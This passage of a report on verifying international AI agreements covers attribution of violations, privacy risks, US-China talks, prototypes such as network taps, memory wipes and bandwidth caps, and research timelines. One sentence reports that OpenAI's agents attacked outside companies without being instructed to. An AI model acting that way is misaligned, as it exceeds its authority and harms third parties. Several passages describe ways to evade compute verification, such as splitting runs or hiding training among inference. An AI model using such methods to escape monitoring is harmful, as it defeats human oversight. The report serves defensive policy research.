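The steps also take time. If the first three lasted 30 days each, a 90-day training run could finish before the Verifier asked for a pause. Daley argues that detecting a run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Daley therefore recommends monitoring during training, quick procedures for challenging a suspicious run, and escalating penalties, such as extra inspections followed by a loss of market access. The parties could reverse either penalty if an accusation proved wrong.

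### Who is responsible for a violation?

Suppose the investigation finds that a company from state A ordered a forbidden training run through a subsidiary, using chips that belong to a cloud provider in state B. The company may have acted alone, or its government may have told it to do so. The cloud provider may have known only the name on the account. Evidence from the chips can establish what they computed, but it will rarely show who gave the order. Investigators need contracts, payment records, messages or witnesses to establish that.

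Renting computing power abroad already complicates chip controls. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Several organizations could also divide a training run among themselves. If an agreement required monitoring above 10²⁶ FLOP, three companies could each use 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and combine the results. Each would be under the threshold, but the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶. The Verifier would have to show that the three runs were one project, for example by finding that each later run began with weights from an earlier one.

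An agreement can make attribution less urgent by requiring every state to stop violations by its companies and on its territory, whoever ordered them. A government might have 14 days to halt the work, secure the model and open the records. If it did, the company would face punishment under national law, but a refusal would count as the government's own violation. A government could still order secret work and blame a company once the work was discovered, so repeated "private" violations would have to carry consequences for the state too. The same rule could cover runs that nobody ordered. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies without being told to, and a treaty that punished only deliberate acts would not cover a similar incident.

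### Dangers of verification and proposed guardrails

Even an honest Verifier may learn too much. Daley points out that harmless-looking totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are, especially when combined with satellite images, hiring and publications. A rival could also store the data and analyze them years later with better AI. Daley proposes a standard called filterability, under which the parties can separate evidence of compliance from everything else. The inspected state could check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Experts would test how much leaks when someone repeats a query many times or combines the answers with other data. Daley acknowledges that nobody has shown this to work against a state, and that no agreement can control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

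Verification could also expand surveillance of ordinary people, because checks on deployed models may require companies to keep users' prompts. Besides the short retention periods described earlier, Baker and colleagues suggest exempting customers with little data, and checking the identities of a few of them to confirm that they really are small customers. Companies could also keep the data encrypted in the customer's own country. Alternatively, the Verifier could choose hashes at random, without seeing the data behind them, and the company would store only the data matching those hashes. This would greatly reduce the private text in storage, but a Prover might adjust its behavior if it learns which requests are in the sample while it is still answering users.

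The third danger is concentrated power. Inspectors who know about every large AI project would have valuable information, and officials who could switch off chips would have power over anyone who depended on them. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve such a shutdown. If the accused state must be one of them, it can block every penalty, but if its rivals can act without it, they can use false accusations to slow its AI industry. Including states outside the rivalry in the vote would make both kinds of abuse harder.

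The leading AI powers might also use a verification body to preserve their lead. The IAEA reserves 13 of its 35 board seats for states with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22 with regional balance in mind. A similar board would give countries without frontier AI some say over the inspectors, but not the expertise to challenge a technical finding.

### Prospects for the United States and China

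The United States and China began official talks on AI in 2026 but have not yet discussed verification. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to hold talks on AI safety. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced this as a formal outcome, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. The first dialogue took place in September as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to meet again in November, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

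US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the US and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither side had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

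Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work in practice. The commitment would be very hard to check because inspectors would need access to military command systems. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

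Both countries have skeptics. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI rules in Shenzhen, while Xi called for coordination on safety. Trump had said in September that new guardrails might make the United States lose its lead. Bessent supports the dialogue but calls a technological lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Baker and colleagues write that some in China argue that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. New US chip restrictions may strengthen those arguments, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the restrictions to test the improvement in relations.

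Even some arguments for the talks could increase suspicion. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former US officials' view that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials have reason to worry about that, and American officials could worry that China would gain similar insight into the US.

Unofficial work has gone further. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih and colleagues published their paper on US-Chinese verification. They draw on earlier cooperation between the two countries and discuss how to develop verification methods that both trust. They acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and that acceptable arrangements will require more research, testing, and contact with governments and industry. The paper shows that researchers from both countries can agree on a description of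 the problem, though it does not commit either government to anything.

Joint technical work could begin without a treaty. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Daley cites this as evidence that shared testing can come before political agreement, but thinks AI is moving too fast for the work to take that long. Daley instead proposes short rounds of tests, at first in parallel or through unofficial contacts, to measure what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. Panda and McKeon also recommend preparing while agreement seems unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification experts. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, suggests limited sharing of methods for detecting dangerous abilities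 in models. Governments would handle the more sensitive subjects, and unofficial dialogues would cover the rest.

The main objection to joint work is that it could teach a rival how to evade the checks or improve its own AI. The two sides can reduce this risk by starting with public models, older chips and equipment built only for the trial. For example, American and Chinese teams could each hide a training run in a small test cluster while the other team tries to find it with an agreed set of sensors. Both governments would then have measured the error rates themselves, and could use the same numbers when arguing about how much uncertainty to accept.

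## What research is under way, and in what order should it be done?

Joint trials need working equipment, and engineers have so far built only parts of it. Baker and colleagues propose developing the technology and trying it in pilot projects, then having world-class attackers try to defeat it. Only after that would companies manufacture it in quantity and states adopt it. A flaw costs far less to fix in a prototype than after two governments have installed the same device in hundreds of data centers.

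Following this order strictly takes time. If development takes 12 months, attack testing takes six, and manufacture and installation take another six, the equipment is ready after 24 months. If the attackers find a flaw that takes six months to fix and three to retest, that becomes 33 months.

States could overlap the stages when equipment is cheap. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data center's price, or under $500,000 for a $5 billion data center. A state could install the taps early, keep their hashes inside the building until testing was over, and throw the taps away if they failed. Security features in AI chips need to go through the stages in order, because fixing a flaw might mean replacing the chips.

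### Which problems block others?

Baker and colleagues divide the open problems into hardware, software and organizational work. Organizational work, such as setting up a whistleblower office, can start now because it needs little new technology. Programmers can test much of the software on rented chips, as Cankaya did when testing exact reruns. Hardware work usually takes the longest, and other tasks often depend on it.

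| Unfinished work | What has to wait for it |
|---|---|
| A secure verification cluster | Reruns and tests that use a Prover's real secrets (1.A and 1.B) |
| Exactly repeatable training at full scale | Exact reruns of training, and zero-knowledge proofs that build on them |
| Reliable reruns | Compute accounting, which needs to know how much work the declared jobs involved (2.A) |
| A way to measure a chip's clock speed from outside | Tight limits on hidden work from power readings (2.A) |
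| A registry of new chips | Confidence that known data centers hold nearly all the chips (2.B) |

The verification cluster is the most urgent hardware, because two subgoals depend on it in both layers that use external devices. The registry is also urgent, because inspectors will have to track down every chip sold before it starts. If the world's AI computing capacity doubles every year, each year of delay doubles the capacity outside the registry. Governments could begin registering chips at home before they negotiate a treaty. Harack and colleagues argue more generally that early research and government policy can make later agreements easier by reducing their costs and security concerns.

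### Prototypes and testbeds

Amodo is building a pilot system for reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system combines network taps with DiFR, the statistical check on a model's outputs described earlier. The company also works on hashing network traffic, analyzing power draw and wiping memory.

The work on memory wipes shows how much a pilot can change an estimate. Filling 30 terabytes of disks with random data would take ten minutes at the speed of a fast network connection, as calculated earlier. But samdorey's *Memory Wipes*, which reports Amodo's experiments, found that real disks are much slower. A one-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second averaged only 160 and took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. Wiping a GB200, a newer Nvidia system, could take more than 24 hours if it had 15 terabytes of disks. Amodo estimates that a GB200 tray would take 43 minutes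 without the disks.

Sending random data to a whole rack would also be slow, so Amodo has the Prover's machine generate the data from a short seed. The Verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer, which is too short to recalculate a missing value. This protection takes a lot of computing because the machine has to calculate many values it doesn't keep. A simple version would have needed 61 hours to fill 130 gigabytes of memory. Amodo reduced the time by dividing the memory into small pieces and filling them in parallel. It also corrected its first published results, which left out part of the security requirement.

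Amodo now wants to know whether data centers could keep their disks outside the computing trays. That would be easier in a new building than in an existing one, so an early answer would help companies that are now planning data centers.

Scher and Thiergart used calculations to justify the cap on traffic between groups of chips. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* later tested the cap on AI chips and found that limited bandwidth does separate training from inference. MIRI adds that Amodo has built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of a single server tray.

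The startup Lucid Computing concentrates on attacks. According to Amodo, Lucid is adding monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, which plays the attacker, controls the test plan there and publishes the results, including failures. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* explains that power readings, network data, reruns and signed statements from chips can sometimes support the same claim. The testbed should show which combinations survive attack, and at what cost. Because Lucid is attacking prototypes while others are still developing them, it should expose bad designs sooner than a separate testing stage would.

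In May 2026, the nonprofits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on these methods, called AViD, with more than 100 researchers and engineers. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports particular interest in proving which version of a model is running. Current methods appear able to do this, and AI companies have their own reason to want it, since it would reveal whether an insider had tampered with a model. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype.

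The workshop's account of other methods is more cautious. Confidential Computing still has the limits on model size and physical security described earlier. Zero-knowledge proofs have become much faster over the past two years, and real-time proofs for frontier models look increasingly plausible in the coming years. Participants suggested evidence about training as a topic for future research. They also want designs that don't require companies to replace data center hardware. Baker presented one that would use challenges to a machine's memory to show what a data center is doing.

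Most current progress is in checking inference, although many proposed rules concern training. Starting with inference still makes sense, because if a Verifier can confirm that a group of chips spent all its time running known models, it has also ruled out training on those chips.

### "Plan A" as a verification program

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* builds on the same idea. It describes a future in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. It calls this course Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

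The plan's verification program would let monitored chips run approved models but not train new ones. Data centers would lose the fast network that racks use to exchange data during training, and each rack's remaining connection would have a strict bandwidth limit. Operators would periodically wipe the racks' memory. Verifiers would tap the traffic and rerun samples using the approved code and weights.

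Limits on bandwidth and regular memory wipes reinforce one another. A rack limited to sending 10 megabytes a second would need about 28 hours to send a one-terabyte update to a hidden model. If the operator has to wipe the rack's memory every 12 hours, the update is erased before it can be fully sent. A cheater who compressed the update would need less time, so the wipes might have to be more frequent. But if slow disks make each wipe take 24 hours, a 12-hour schedule is impossible and this part of the plan is delayed.

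Amodo published a status report on 17 engineering workstreams that the approach needs. Lucid and *Fides*, an open-source testbed written for Plan A, describe some of its grades:

| Amodo's grade | Examples |
|---|---|
| Active | Algorithms for reruns, ways to cope with inference that does not repeat exactly |
| Not on track | Security of the rerun servers, reporting of results, trustworthy installation of taps, physical security and audits, protection against hidden signals |
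| Not started | Attack tests of reruns, a fully reproducible inference system, reproducible network traffic |
| Uncertain | Memory wipes |

Lucid Computing concludes that the algorithms have advanced significantly, but almost everything else needed to deploy them has not. This gap is serious because a state is more likely to attack a poorly guarded server than a sound algorithm.

*Fides* also shows how much can be done with software alone. It leaves out six of the 17 workstreams because it classes them as entirely physical. In one test, a simulated data center hid a training step among ordinary requests. The Verifier had about a 46 percent chance of catching this in each inspection period, so its chance of catching it at least once in ten periods was above 99 percent (1 − 0.54¹⁰). Because the chip activity was simulated, the test checks the method's logic but provides little evidence of how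 well it would work on real chips.

Critics doubt that governments would adopt Plan A. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the plan's writers assume the political change on which everything else depends. Friedman also cites the writers' own estimates, which individually give the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. In their analysis, the agreement has about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

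Those odds are a reason to begin with components that would be useful without Plan A. A network tap or a secure verification cluster could serve many agreements, and companies could use a proof of which model is running even without a treaty. Removing the fast network from a data center makes sense only under a rule that bans training there, so states can postpone removing it until they agree on such a rule.

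### People, money and hardware

IFP estimates that, "by some optimistic measures", barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. Divided evenly among Amodo's 17 workstreams, that would be about three people each. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* adds that the field lacks a shared vision as well as people, and that clear goals would help it hire and raise funds.

Some support is available for newcomers. The AViD workshop's organizers offered research grants with quick decisions, and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, ran an incubator for people starting organizations or joining existing ones. IFP ran a call for proposals that included verification, offering $10,000 for each winning proposal and help finding funders and a team. Amodo, Lucid and RAND were hiring engineers and researchers.

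Hardware costs far more than such small awards can cover. According to IFP, one state-of-the-art AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a rack-scale system costs more than $3 million. An ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. But useful work can begin with less. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that small demonstrations made from off-the-shelf parts can come close to representing the real system.

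Sharing equipment would also help. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton, who runs Amodo, offers other researchers the use of the company's cluster in Sheffield and urges the British government to start by joining existing projects. tomsmilton acknowledges that Amodo would benefit.

Equipping the world's data centers would be a much larger project. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast about Plan A, put the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars and say the plan would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. For a $5 billion data center, that means $5–50 million. This is at least ten times the estimate for taps at its edge alone, because Plan A needs much more equipment. For now, the shortage of engineers and tested designs is a greater obstacle than the eventual cost.

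### IFP's proposed program

IFP argues that no organization has a mandate to make sure verification technology is ready if governments need it soon. It therefore proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main center for evaluating AI models. The consortium would decide which claims the technology should verify, set deadlines and give grants to technical teams.

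Philanthropists could start the consortium without the government, but IFP thinks official involvement would probably be crucial. The government could persuade rival companies to cooperate and tell engineers which claims an international agreement would require. Its participation would also build confidence that the technology is viable.

The consortium would first give researchers shared hardware that they could modify, attack and break. It would then offer prizes for well-defined problems, such as recognizing types of workload from sensor readings or producing cryptographic proofs faster. Prizes let a funder pay only for success, but entrants have to cover their own costs until they win. That would favor established teams, because one server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

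A larger contest would avoid this problem by giving selected teams equipment and research budgets:

1. AI companies and governments suggest agreements that they might want to verify.
2. Teams submit designs for verification systems, and expert judges choose the best.
3. Each chosen team gets a cluster of less than 1 megawatt and runs real AI workloads on it.
4. The teams make mock agreements with one another about how they will use their chips.
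5. Teams win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team broke one.

Such a contest would measure how often skilled people detect skilled cheating, which nobody has measured yet. But the clusters would hold fewer than about 1,000 H100s, and a check that works on them might still miss a forbidden job among a million chips. The contestants would also have less money and time than a government.

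IFP also wants the consortium to coordinate building a pilot data center that combines all the components, probably after several smaller attempts. US intelligence agencies would look for ways to evade its checks. They have the right skills, but an agency that finds a flaw may want to keep it secret and exploit it in a rival's data centers. The pilot would therefore also need attackers who have agreed to disclose everything they find.

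Two government programs would support this work. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund complete prototypes, as it did in Project Vela, which helped verify the 1963 test ban treaty. The National Science Foundation would fund the underlying science. IFP thinks government money is necessary because the technology is too far from commercial use for industry to develop it alone.

### Will the tools arrive in time?

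The published estimates differ widely because they are for different tools. The last column of the table assumes that a full effort starts in January 2027.

| Tool | Estimated time | Ready by |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, whistleblower programs and other human sources (Scher and Thiergart) | Within a year | End of 2027 |
| Plan A's verification technology (Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*) | 1 to 2 years | January 2028 to January 2029 |
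| Cap on traffic between groups of chips (Scher and Thiergart) | Less than 2 years | End of 2028 |
| Deployable proof of concept for zero-knowledge proofs of training (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | About 3 years | January 2030 |
| Checks on the content of data center computing (Harack and colleagues) | 5 years | January 2032 |
| Security features in most AI chips (an estimate cited by Ansari) | 5½ to 8 years | Mid-2032 to January 2035 |

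AI, and the way AI research is done, may change a great deal before most of these dates. IFP cites statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028. It also cites a simple forecast by METR that AI will be able to do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. In November, METR found that public models could complete tasks up to 27 hours long with a 50 percent success rate, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued over a two-year verification project, the length would reach about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. With the slower doubling time of seven months that IFP used, it would reach about 290 hours.

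AI can also speed up some parts of verification research. Suppose a two-year project consists of 12 months of design and programming followed by 12 months of manufacture, installation and physical testing. If AI makes the design and programming four times as fast but the rest takes as long as before, the project still takes 15 months. Governments can shorten the project further by ordering parts, choosing pilot sites and hiring inspectors while the design work continues.

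This favors a program in which states set up human sources and chip registries now, while engineers spend the next two years building taps, bandwidth limits and a first verification cluster. Work on secure chips should also start now because it takes longest, but a first agreement shouldn't depend on it.

### If the tools are late

If verification tools aren't ready in time, governments could still reach a cruder agreement, which might mean switching off most AI chips. IFP names large-scale inspections as the other option and expects intelligence agencies to do much of the checking, so it wants US agencies to start mapping foreign computing capacity now.

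A worldwide shutdown would lose about $970 million a day in rent, assuming that all 20.2 million frontier chips Epoch AI counted would otherwise be rented out at $2 per chip-hour. This is a rough estimate because chips differ in price. In about ten days, the lost rent would exceed the single-digit billions of dollars that Plan A's first equipment might cost. Preparing the equipment would therefore be a good investment even if the chance of needing it were fairly small.

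There may be a middle course. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that aggressive but targeted measures could probably delay progress by at least a year if governments introduced them early enough. Data centers might have to account for more than 95 percent of their computing or memory, reproduce their outputs closely, and wipe their memory every few minutes. Wiping memory that often is the clearest obstacle, because Amodo's fastest estimate for wiping one GB200 tray is 43 minutes. This course also depends on unfinished engineering research.

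Amodo argues for developing several verification schemes, so that governments have a choice when they need one. The argument against this is that 50 people are too few to develop them all. Suppose that one scheme would have a 60 percent chance of being ready in time if everyone worked on it. Splitting the same people across three schemes would make it more likely that at least one was ready only if each had more than about a 26 percent chance, assuming their failures were independent (1 − 0.74³ ≈ 0.6). The failures would not be fully independent, because the schemes would share suppliers, experts and perhaps a verification cluster, so each would need a higher chance than that.

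Researchers can reduce this conflict by starting with taps, hashing, a verification cluster and a chip registry, which would be useful whether states later chose to cap training, test models before release or allow only inference. Meanwhile, a few small teams could pursue alternatives with different weaknesses, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which could replace the cluster if nobody can make it secure enough.
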